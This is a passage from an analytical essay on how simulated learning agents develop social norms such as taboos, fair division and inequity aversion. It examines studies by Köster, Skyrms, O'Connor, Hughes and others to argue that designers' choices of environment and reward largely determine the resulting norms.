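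Agents could also fire a beam at each other. Eating a taboo berry marked an agent with a change of colour that the others could see but the agent itself couldn't. If the beam hit a marked agent, the shooter made a net gain of 15 points, the target lost 35, and the mark disappeared. If it hit an unmarked agent, the shooter lost 20 points and the target still lost 35.

Köster and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents, 8 of which took part in any one episode of 1,000 steps. They compared three conditions:

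- no taboo, so that agents never became marked;
- a taboo on the poisonous berry;
- the same taboo, plus one on a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when there was a taboo, because the punishment beam hit them soon after they ate it, which made it easier to learn that eating the berry led to a bad outcome. After the early stages of training, groups with a taboo earned more total reward than groups without one, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

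More surprisingly, groups with the additional, pointless taboo on the harmless berry earned significantly more for part of training than groups with only the useful taboo. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found this difference in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for making ten comparisons. The pointless taboo had no significant benefit in the other periods, so it sped up learning without permanently raising the groups' earnings.

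The second taboo seems to have helped by giving the agents more practice at punishing. With two taboo berries, there were more offenders early on, and agents need the same skills to spot, chase and hit a marked offender whichever berry it ate. Better enforcement then taught the agents to avoid both berries sooner, including the poisonous one. The researchers checked this by putting single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents from the two-taboo groups were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

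Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among those with two taboos, the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and could easily have been due to chance. The practice explanation is plausible, but the controlled comparison between conditions is better evidence for it than these correlations.

Köster and colleagues gave their agents an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing offenders, and say they have not shown that punishment would evolve. They also decided which berries were taboo. The agents learned for themselves how to recognise and catch offenders, and how to avoid offending themselves.

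The pointless taboo was useful only because it accompanied a useful one. Köster and colleagues did not train a group with the pointless taboo alone. Such a group would have spent effort on enforcement and given up a good food without preventing any poisoning, and the agents' rewards for punishing would not have reflected this.

### A group that settles on its own norm

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents have to find out for themselves what their group disapproves of. Every punishment is public. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a network that estimates the probability $\Psi$ that the group would punish a given agent in a given situation. Training then adds a bonus or penalty to the agent's ordinary reward:

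$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not punish} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so agents lost more reward by punishing against the group's pattern than they gained by punishing with it. The designers thus gave agents a motive to punish whatever the group punishes, but did not specify what the group would punish.

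One of their test worlds has red, green and blue berries, and agents can replant a patch in any colour. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by concentrating on one. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time away from eating, so each agent gains by leaving the work to others. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and turns grey when it eats, so the others can see what it has been doing.

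Early in training, the agents punish more or less at random. Suppose that, by chance, they punish those who have planted red slightly more often than those who have planted blue. The classifiers learn this pattern, and agents start earning a bonus for punishing red planters. Planting red becomes riskier, so more agents switch to blue, and the pattern gets stronger. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It made their groups much better than groups of ordinary learners at concentrating on a single colour, and their total rewards also rose.

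Some of the groups settled on blue. If berries of every colour grow equally well, switching from blue to red would benefit half of the agents and leave the others no worse off once the new crop was established. But a single agent that starts planting red gets punished and has almost no effect on how fast red berries grow. The agents therefore keep enforcing a stable norm that none of them has reason to prefer.

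The stability also depended partly on the researchers stopping the classifiers' training after 50 million steps. When training continued, in a different test world, the group's rewards rose sharply early on and then quickly fell. One possible reason is that once all the agents have stopped doing something, the classifiers get no more examples of it and stop predicting that the group will disapprove. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

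### Punishment that adapts

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) object to studies that reward agents for punishing, since punishers in real life usually lose something by it. Their agents lose reward every time they punish. They first train a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would most reduce the punisher's reward. The punisher treats an action as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all the actions were equally likely. The penalty increases with that probability, and the agent punishes less often if earlier punishments haven't reduced the other agent's defections.

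Their analysis uses a public goods game with five agents. Each has one point and can keep it or put it into a pool, which triples and is then split equally. An agent that contributes gets back 3/5 of a point, so it loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines non-contributors $\delta$, contributing becomes the better choice when

$$4\delta > 0.4, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta > 0.1$$

In the experiments, a fine of at least 0.3 produced full cooperation at every tested cost of punishing. In a version with partial contributions, penalties fell as contributions rose. Relative to a penalty of 1 for contributing nothing, the penalty was 0.79 for contributing 0.1 and 0.70 for contributing 0.2.

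This resembles the human idea that punishment should fit the crime because Tang and colleagues wrote the proportionality into the formula. They also did not address why a selfish agent would punish at all. A fixed formula determines whether and how hard an agent punishes, so the agent never learns to leave punishing to others. In their analysis, an agent loses the same amount by punishing whether or not it contributes, so the loss cancels out.

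The definition of defection is even further from a moral one. An action counts as defection because it lowers the punisher's reward. In the games that Tang and colleagues chose, actions that harm the punisher mostly harm the group too, and their method achieved higher group rewards than the alternatives. But if an agent lives by taking apples from its neighbours, a neighbour that guards its tree lowers the thief's reward. By this definition the neighbour is defecting, and the thief will punish it.

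In the comparison with other methods, Tang and colleagues also ran Vinitsky's type of agent in the Coin Game, where the two agents ended up punishing every action. The agents earned reward just for punishing in line with the classifier, and neither learned to collect coins. Two agents are too few to represent a society, and a method often does worse in a rival's tests than in its inventors' own. Still, nothing in the bonus for punishing with the group prevents a norm against every action.

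### Why the machinery doesn't depend on the rule

All of this enforcement works in the same way. If breaking a rule gains an agent $g$ points, and the others catch it with probability $c$ and take away $L$ points, it will learn to comply roughly when

$$cL > g$$

For the harmless taboo berry, $g$ is 4 and $L$ is 35, so agents learn to avoid it once they expect punishment more than about 11% of the time. The inequality doesn't include the forbidden act's effect on others. A rule against poisoning the group's food and a rule against helping outsiders would be equally stable if they were equally tempting to break and equally well enforced. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper that Köster and colleagues cite, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

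Enforcement alone therefore gives no reason to expect that the agents' norms match moral truth. If a group of agents punishes an act, we can infer that punishing it is rewarded, or once was, whether the act is eating the poisonous berries or the harmless blue ones.

Reciprocity is somewhat more selective. An agent that can always defect will not keep cooperating if defection would earn it more, so cooperation between two such agents has to leave each at least as well off as mutual defection would. On views that tie morality to mutual benefit, that might have some moral significance. But extortion also meets this condition, since the extorter's partner earns 1.91 points per round instead of the 1 point from mutual defection. The condition therefore allows many arrangements that most people would call unfair.

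None of these experiments included competition between groups, which might eliminate bad norms because groups with costly rules earn less. Köster and colleagues think that, in their framework, such competition would act on the general practice of punishing whatever the group forbids, rather than on individual norms. Their results suggest that a pointless rule could survive this competition, because in the middle of training the richest groups were those that also punished agents for eating a harmless berry.

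## What the designers put into the environment

To build a simulated orchard, someone has to decide how many apples grow, how far an agent can see and whether it can hit its neighbour. These decisions involve no human text and don't mention morality, but they can settle which norm the agents end up with. Every designer of such a world has to choose at least:

- what agents can do, including whether they can punish, leave or communicate;
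- how scarce food is;
- who meets whom;
- what agents remember, and whether they know each other's reputations;
- whether agents carry visible group markers;
- how long the game lasts.

Whether full cooperation can be an equilibrium depends on the game's length. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the game continues after each round with probability $w$. The harshest response to a defector is to defect against it in every later round. Against a partner that starts by cooperating and responds this way, an agent that always cooperates earns $3/(1-w)$ on average, and one that always defects earns $5 + w/(1-w)$. Always cooperating earns at least as much only if $w \ge 1/2$, that is, if games last two rounds or more on average. In shorter games, full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. If the agents know exactly which round is the last, it isn't an equilibrium at any length,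 because defection in the last round can't be punished later. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

### Three ways to ask for cake

In a simpler version of the ten-apple game, two agents divide a cake, and each can demand only a third, half or two thirds of it. As before, both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. The table shows what an agent receives.

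| Its demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1/3 (modest)** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **1/2 (fair)** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **2/3 (greedy)** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied this game in a large population whose members meet at random. Let $m$, $f$ and $g$ be the fractions of modest, fair and greedy agents. The average payoffs, which Skyrms sets out in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, are

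$$U_m = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad U_f = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - g), \qquad U_g = \tfrac{2}{3}\,m$$

Each fraction then changes according to the replicator equation. For modest agents this is

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = m\,(U_m - \bar{U})$$

where $\bar{U}$ is the average payoff in the whole population. A demand becomes more common if it earns more than the average, and less common if it earns less. The equation started out as a model of biological reproduction, but Skyrms notes that it also describes several kinds of imitation and is a limiting case of reinforcement learning.

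A population in which everyone demands half is stable. If 98% of agents are fair, 1% are modest and 1% are greedy, fair agents earn 0.495 on average, modest ones 0.333 and greedy ones less than 0.007, so both minorities shrink. Skyrms shows that every population with more than 70% fair agents ends up entirely fair.

An even split between modest and greedy agents is also stable. Greedy agents meet a modest partner half the time, so they earn 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as modest agents. Half of a fair newcomer's partners are greedy, so it earns 1/4 by demanding half, and fair agents die out. If the greedy fraction rises to 55%, greedy agents earn 0.30 and become less common again. The average payoff is 1/3, compared with 1/2 in the fair population, because in a quarter of meetings two greedy agents get nothing, and in another quarter two modest agents leave a third of the cake unclaimed.

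A population's starting mix determines which of the two outcomes it reaches. A population of 50% modest, 40% greedy and 10% fair agents, for example, moves toward the unequal mix. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) simulated a version with ten dimes to divide, starting from 100,000 randomly chosen populations. In 62,209 cases everyone ended up demanding five dimes. In 27,469 cases the population settled on a mix of agents demanding four and agents demanding six, and in the remaining 10,322 the demands were further apart. With the money divided more finely or more coarsely, between 57% and 63% of starting populations reached equal division.

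In laboratory experiments, people who play this game split the money equally. A designer who simulated a single population would therefore have roughly a 60% chance of finding that the agents split it equally too, and might not discover that the same rules often produce a different result.

### Who meets whom

In a second version of the model, Skyrms let like meet like more often than chance. If a fraction $x$ of the population makes a certain demand, an agent making that demand meets another of its own kind with probability

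$$x + e\,(1 - x)$$

When $e = 0$, agents meet at random, and when $e = 1$, they meet only their own kind. At $e = 1/5$, every population that contains some fair agents ends up entirely fair.

The reason is that greedy agents now meet each other more often, so a population of only modest and greedy agents settles at 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy, where both types still earn a third. A few fair newcomers would meet each other often enough to earn 0.35, so they would spread. In general, the newcomers earn $1/4 + e/2$, which is more than a third once $e$ exceeds 1/6. A fairly small change in who meets whom can therefore remove the unequal outcome.

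Alexander and Skyrms found a similar effect without setting $e$ directly. They placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each agent bargained with its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful neighbour if it had done better. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, after about 16 generations on average. When they kept the copying rule but gave every agent new random partners each generation, the figure fell to about 68%. Changing the copying rule while keeping the neighbours fixed made almost no difference. How the agents learned therefore mattered much less than the grid, which a programmer might choose just because it is easy to draw.

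D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask why we should expect agents to meet others of their own kind. Fair agents benefit from seeking each other out and greedy agents from avoiding each other, while modest agents have no reason to prefer one partner over another. When only the fair agents favoured their own kind, with $e = 0.2$, some starting populations again ended in the unequal mix. The set of such populations grew by about 67% when greedy agents could also avoid each other to a similar degree, and by roughly another 13% when being choosy carried a penalty.

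Skyrms replies that his second model is structurally stable, meaning that sufficiently small changes to its equations don't alter the overall pattern of outcomes, and that he had called it only "the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice. The result therefore survives a small error in $e$, but D'Arms and colleagues made a larger change by letting each type choose partners in its own interest. Both results can be correct because they describe different environments. Alexander and Skyrms's agents cannot move, so a greedy agent is stuck with its greedy neighbours. If a designer lets agents walk around and recognise each other, D'Arms and colleagues' objection applies.

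Models in which neighbours communicate also tend to produce equal division, according to O'Connor's *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022).

### Coloured agents

In the models so far, all agents are interchangeable. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher who works on the evolution of inequality, surveys what happens when agents carry visible markers that have no other meaning. Suppose some agents are green and the others yellow. They bargain over a cake worth 10 by demanding 3, 5 or 7, and each agent can make one demand of its own colour and a different demand of the other.

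Within each colour, the game works as before. Between colours, three arrangements are stable: both demand 5, greens demand 7 and yellows 3, or greens demand 3 and yellows 7. When greens demand 7 and yellows 3, neither gains by changing. A yellow agent that asks for 5 gets nothing, because the demands then total 12, and a green agent that asks for 5 gives up 2.

The colour markers also remove an advantage that equal division had before. Without markers, the unequal mix wasted a third of the cake because greedy agents often met each other. With markers, every meeting between a green and a yellow agent uses up the whole cake, so the average payoff is 5, the same as under equal division, although yellow agents get less than green ones.

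O'Connor describes a 2001 model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young in which two marked groups usually arrived at equal division, but also regularly settled on each of the unequal arrangements. Other details of the world can make one side more likely to win:

- If one group gets more when bargaining fails, it tends to end up with the larger share. A designer could cause this by letting only green agents leave and find food elsewhere. They would lose little from a failed bargain and so would be slow to learn modest demands.
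- A small group often ends up with less. Its members meet the other colour more often than the majority does, so they adapt first, usually by making safe, low demands.
- If agents can change colour, the unequal arrangements break down, because those who get less adopt the colour of those who get more.

O'Connor lists three minimal conditions for unequal division to arise: agents recognise social categories, treat others differently according to category, and learn to do what benefits them. Many multi-agent worlds could meet these conditions by accident. For example, a programmer might colour the agents so that viewers can tell them apart in a video. If the agents see the same pixels, they can learn to treat each other differently by colour.

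In *Modeling Minimal Conditions for Inequity*, O'Connor (2017) argues that such a model can show how little inequality requires, even if it doesn't match any real society. The model also counts against the idea that self-interested learners reliably discover fairness. But group markers can also have good effects. In *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, Hales (2002) found that having agents judge others by their group's reputation helped promote a norm of possession that reduced aggression.

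### Scarcity, theft and reputation

Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied the effect of scarcity in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two agents collected apples and could fire a beam at each other. Two hits removed an agent from the game for a while, but firing earned no reward in itself. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone, but when apples were scarce they learned to fire much more often, since an agent could collect more while its rival was away. The reward was the same in both cases. A designer who tested only one apple growth rate could have reported that learning agents are peaceful or that they are violent, depending on the rate.

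In Spronck and Berendsen's *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies* (2009), food had the opposite effect, and agents stole more when there was more of it. The researchers put 200 agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Each agent lost 10 units of health per round and died when it had none left. It followed a handful of rules for when to wander, forage, steal or share. The agents did not learn during their lives, but they passed their rules on to their children with occasional random changes, so rules that helped agents survive and reproduce became more common. After 20,000 rounds, nearly half of all actions were thefts.

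The two results are compatible because aggression has different benefits in the two environments. Leibo and colleagues' beam only removed a competitor, which brings little benefit when apples are plentiful. Spronck and Berendsen's thieves took 25 units of health from a victim, while a cell of food gave at most 20. Stealing could therefore yield more than foraging no matter how much food there was, and more food may have meant more neighbours worth robbing. In the basic version, victims also could not remember who had robbed them.

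Spronck and Berendsen then added family ties, memory and reputation. The table shows how often agents stole and shared in each version, averaged over 20 runs.

| World | Stealing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Agents remember how others treated them | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Everyone knows whether an agent has given or stolen more | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| One gift gives an agent a friendly reputation for life | 37.8% | 3.7% |
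| One theft gives an agent a hostile reputation for life | 20.0% | 0.2% |
| Weak children, parents with a built-in instinct to share | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Weak children, no instinct, 900 starting agents, stealing impossible | 0% | 15.5% |

Small changes to how reputation worked had large effects. A lasting record of theft cut stealing by more than half but did not increase sharing. A lasting record of generosity produced some sharing, but theft remained common. One likely reason is that an agent could keep a good reputation after a single gift, even if it stole for the rest of its life.

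The highest rate of sharing, 15.5% in the last row, came from a world where agents had few alternatives to sharing. Spronck and Berendsen had made children too weak to survive without help, and their first 20 societies all died out within 150 rounds. A built-in parental instinct kept the children alive, but the agents' evolved rules still contained almost no sharing. The researchers then removed the instinct, made stealing impossible and started with an agent in every cell. Only 20 of 2,000 societies survived, and the 15.5% comes from those 20. In this world, a society dies out if parents don't feed their children, so the survivors had to be ones where parents do.

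Spronck and Berendsen acknowledge that altruism towards family evolved "only with highly specific parameters", but still think their results lend credibility to an evolutionary explanation of human morality. The results show that sharing can evolve from simple rules, but they are much weaker evidence that it tends to evolve, since most of the worlds produced societies of foragers and thieves.

### Punishing those who do not punish

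A well-known simulation of norms gave opposite results when other researchers changed details that seemed unimportant. In Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), players get repeated chances to cheat. Cheating earns a player 3 points and takes 1 from every other player. Anyone who sees the cheating can punish it, which takes 9 points from the cheater and 2 from the punisher. Players differ in how readily they cheat and how readily they punish, and the traits of successful players spread.

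Punishment deters cheating, which benefits everyone, including players who never punish and so never lose the 2 points. These players outscore the punishers, so a norm against cheating can fade. Robert Axelrod's suggested solution was a metanorm, which he defined as a willingness to punish people who fail to enforce a norm. Players who leave enforcement to others can then lose points too, and in his simulations the metanorm kept cheating rare.

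Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and found that they could get the opposite results by running it for longer, slightly changing some parameters or changing arbitrary assumptions. Axelrod's explanation of how metanorms work may still be right, but his simulations don't show that metanorms generally sustain a norm.

The length of the run is an especially awkward setting because researchers may have no principled reason to stop at one point rather than another. It also matters for agents that learn, such as those in Vinitsky and colleagues' groups, whose rewards fell again when training continued.

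### Influence without intention

A designer might reply that none of these choices expressed a moral view. Programmers use a grid because it is simple, colour the agents to make them easier to follow, and end a run when they need the computer for something else. If so, the agents' norms may depend on the environment but not on anyone's moral beliefs.

This is partly right. A choice that has nothing to do with the designers' moral beliefs can push the agents away from those beliefs as easily as toward them. Nothing suggests that Spronck and Berendsen approve of theft, but the amounts they chose for a theft and a meal helped produce a society of thieves.

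However, an outcome that the designers didn't intend isn't therefore good evidence about morality. Suppose a designer tosses a coin to decide whether agents bargain with neighbours or with strangers, and that choice determines whether they divide the cake equally. Their verdict would be independent of human opinion, but it would be no better evidence of what is fair than the coin toss.

Some choices that designers make for convenience also favour human moral ideas. It is easier to program identical agents than agents with different needs, strengths and alternatives. Alexander and Skyrms explicitly assume that neither bargainer is especially needy or especially entitled, which simplifies their model and also makes equal division the obviously just outcome. O'Connor's survey shows that differences in power and group size make unequal division more likely. The simplest world to build therefore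 favours equality, which many designers already think is fair. It also tends to leave out beings too weak to fight back, because agents with identical abilities can all retaliate.

Designers may also copy scarcity, families and gossip from human life because they are familiar. If the agents then develop norms like ours, both sets of norms may be adaptations to the same conditions, which would be a hidden common cause of the agreement.

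A designer who starts with no particular norm in mind can still develop a preference after seeing the first results. Spronck and Berendsen write of their "initial dismay" when all 20 societies with weak children died out, and they kept changing the world until some survived. Because they reported each step, readers can see how much adjustment it took to get parents to share. If they had published only the last version, selfish agents would have seemed to discover sharing readily. Generating worlds at random would leave less room for such adjustment, although someone would still have to decide which worlds the generator can produce.

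## What the designers put into the reward

A designer who wants agents to share apples can add a bonus for sharing without changing the orchard. Few researchers reward sharing so directly, but many tie an agent's reward to how well the other agents are doing. Others reward agents only for the apples they collect. When agents act in line with a moral view, their behavior is weaker evidence of independent moral reasoning the more of that view the reward already contains.

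### Ethical theories written as formulas

Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi turned whole ethical theories into rewards in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent got 3 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner 1. A selfish agent's reward was its own payoff. The moral agents instead had the following rewards, where $R_M$ is the agent's own payoff in the round and $R_O$ is its opponent's.

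| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $R_M + R_O$ |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | $1 - \dfrac{\lvert R_M - R_O\rvert}{R_M + R_O}$ |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. Deontologists judge actions by duties or rules, here the rule of returning cooperation. Virtue ethics focuses on good character, represented here by equality and kindness. A fifth agent gave equal weight to both.

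By the end of training, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents never defected, and selfish agents exploited them every time. Much of this follows from the reward formulas. The kindness agent is rewarded for cooperating, whatever the outcome. For the utilitarian agent, cooperating raises the total payoff by one point, from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 4 to 5 if it defects. Neither agent faced a dilemma, because cooperating always earned it a higher reward.

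The deontological agent kept cooperating with a selfish partner that always defected, and its reward cannot explain why. Once its opponent has defected, the agent gets 0 whatever it does, and the most it can earn afterwards is also 0, so the two actions are exactly tied. The program probably picked the first action on its list whenever there was a tie, but an observer could easily mistake this for unconditional generosity.

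The equality agent did not reliably produce the equal outcomes it was rewarded for. Its reward is 1 for both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, since the players receive the same payoff in either case. Two equality agents defected against each other in half of the runs. The equality agent also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, so it produced less equality than they did. With longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate. Its failure reflects the formula and the learning algorithm, and is not evidence against equality as a value, just as the other agents' success is not evidence for kindness.

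Tennant and colleagues designed their agents to study how agents with different moralities affect each other, not to provide independent evidence about morality. They note that they defined the rule-based agents in a way that promotes prosocial behaviour.

### One number that changes the game

Many researchers intervene less heavily. They keep an agent's own payoff in its reward and subtract something for inequality. The usual formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, argue that a concern for equity among some people can explain otherwise puzzling behaviour in laboratory games. For two players with payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$, player $i$'s utility is

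$$U_i = x_i - \alpha\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the player's dislike of being behind and $\beta$ its dislike of being ahead. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $3$ | $-5\alpha$ |
| **Defect** | $5 - 5\beta$ | $1$ |

If the other player cooperates, defecting now yields a reward of $5 - 5\beta$ instead of 5. Once $\beta$ exceeds 0.4, this is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player that switches to cooperation alone gets $-5\alpha$ instead of 1. A designer who raises $\beta$ from 0.39 to 0.41 therefore adds mutual cooperation as a second equilibrium without changing the environment.

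The new equilibrium may still be hard to reach. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating pays more when

$$3p - 5\alpha(1-p) > (5-5\beta)p + (1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1+5\alpha}{5\alpha+5\beta-1}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, cooperating gives a higher reward than defecting only if the partner cooperates more than 87.5% of the time. Untrained agents cooperate about half the time, so they would drift towards defection. If the partner cooperates half the time, cooperating gives the higher reward only when $\beta$ is greater than $0.6 + \alpha$. Fehr and Schmidt think that most people mind being behind more than being ahead. Agents built that way have an $\alpha$ greater than their $\beta$, so they can never meet this condition.

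A designer could try to avoid choosing $\beta$ by measuring it in people. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average $\beta$ of 0.331, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.266 and 0.396. Estimates varied greatly between studies and between individuals. Even if $\beta$ were measured perfectly, the result would still depend on the payoffs the designer chose. At the average $\beta$, exploiting a cooperator in this game is worth about 3.35, which still beats cooperating. If the designer had set the highest payoff at 4 instead of 5, exploitation would be worth only 2.68, and cooperation would be the best reply.

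### Borrowing a dislike of inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put Fehr and Schmidt's terms into the rewards of agents that move around a simulated world. Agents in such a world earn points at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would say little about who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

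$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is agent $j$'s reward at step $t$, and $\gamma\lambda$ sets how slowly old rewards fade.

Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50. Ordinary reward-seeking learners did badly at both.

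The two kinds of inequality aversion helped in different ways. In Cleanup, when agents were penalized for being ahead, two of the five came to clean the river consistently. This worked only if most of the group had the penalty, because such agents are easy to exploit. In Harvest, a single agent with a penalty for being behind could protect the apples by fining those who took too many, although the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. The penalties seem to work as an early warning, since they make overharvesting less rewarding long before the apples run out.

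The same formula can produce both generosity and spite. In one test, an agent started with all the apples and could press a button to send those that remained to an agent in another room. Agents with a penalty for being ahead pressed it, even though they could only lose apples by doing so. In another test, agents with a penalty for being behind pressed a button that removed a richer agent's remaining apples, even though they gained none themselves.

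People in laboratory experiments also give money to strangers, but the agents did not arrive at similar behaviour independently. Economists developed the formula to explain human behaviour, and Hughes and colleagues chose it for that reason. Their agents never saw human writing, but two penalty terms in the reward encoded human moral behaviour.

Hughes and colleagues chose the sizes of the penalties by testing which values made the agents cooperate best, rather than from data on people. They got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, whereas Nunnari and Pozzi's human averages are 0.467 and 0.331. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because Hughes and colleagues applied theirs to running totals.

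Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, show how much depends on such tuning. They retested this type of agent in Cleanup and found that a strong penalty for being ahead stopped the agents from eating apples. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though new apples will soon grow for the cleaner, while nobody is ahead if nobody eats. They then settled on a weak penalty. They tuned the penalties separately for each game and group size, and scored candidates by total reward or by a measure that also favours balance. They reran the chosen settings on fresh random seeds, which guards against lucky runs, but the weights still reflect what the researchers counted as a good outcome.

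The form of the social term matters as well as its size. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents whose reward rose with the average outcome of the others. Groups of five such agents collected about 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Groups with one version of inequality aversion collected about 12% fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Which group did better depends on whether the total or its distribution matters more. Philosophers have long disagreed about that, and a designer takes a position on it by choosing a social term.

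In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to take the size of a moral term from human data too. They used an experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a risky lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner, and rated their own happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much worse people felt about a partner's bad result when they were responsible for it. They then trained two agents on a similar game, with this penalty for the one making the choice:

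$$R = \tfrac{1}{30}\left(\text{own payoff} - w \times \text{partner's shortfall after a risky choice}\right)$$

With the human estimate of $w = 1.118$, agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human figure of 48.4%. They chose it 39.8% of the time with $w = 1$ and 10.1% of the time with no guilt.

This is weak evidence that the estimate is right. The estimate's standard error was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are consistent with a strong guilt effect, no effect or the opposite effect. Each setting also had only one training run. A more precise estimate would make the method better at imitating people, but it would not make the agents independent of them, because the same 40 people supplied the guilt weight, the lotteries and the target that the agents matched.

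### Social terms added to a task

Three other studies from 2026 compare agents with and without a social term in their reward. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for changing speed. The first to cross gains 50. A collision resets both scores to zero and deducts 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian.

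Yang and colleagues collected 3,456 games between people and looked for differences between the good and bad ones. In good games, the outcome became predictable early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better position or speed usually went first. They then trained two reinforcement learning agents. The first agent's reward was based on the task score. The second was also rewarded for increasing both players' expected scores, and penalized for unpredictability and for a mismatch in how far each player put itself first.

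The estimated probability of a collision stayed at about 0.15 with the task reward alone and fell to about 0.05 with the social terms. The task-only agent earned a fairly high score for itself, largely by leaving its partners worse off.

The social terms may not account for all of the improvement, because Yang and colleagues tuned the two rewards separately and the second ended up with twice the penalty for a likely collision. The comparison also gives little evidence about what agents would learn from scratch, because both agents started from a network that imitated human players and faced opponents that imitated people or language models. The norms in the study also came from human behaviour.

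In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if not, both get nothing. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, let the proposer offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the total and let the responder set one of the same numbers as its minimum. Each agent kept two running estimates of what an action was worth. $Q_P$ tracked its own payoff, and $Q_F$ tracked a bonus that it earned whenever both players got the same. It chose actions by the weighted sum

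$$\hat{Q} = (1-\omega)\,Q_P + \omega\, Q_F$$

With the fairness weight $\omega$ set to 0, so that only the agents' own payoffs counted, proposers offered half about 85% of the time. Raising $\omega$ brought this up to nearly 100%, so the moral term explains only that increase.

The 85% depended on a detail of the set-up, so it is weaker evidence for an independent discovery of fairness than it looks. In the first version, each agent could see both players' previous choices. When Zhang and colleagues let the proposer see only its own last offer, agents that sought only their own payoff settled on the lowest offer as proposers and the lowest acceptable minimum as responders. A fairness bonus for the responder alone could then restore equal division. The choice of offers also favored equal division, since one of only three possible offers was an exactly equal split.

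The fairness bonus also goes to two players who both get nothing, because their payoffs are equal. When only fairness was rewarded, responders were about equally likely to demand 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, even though demanding 0.8 meant rejecting an equal split and leaving both players with nothing.

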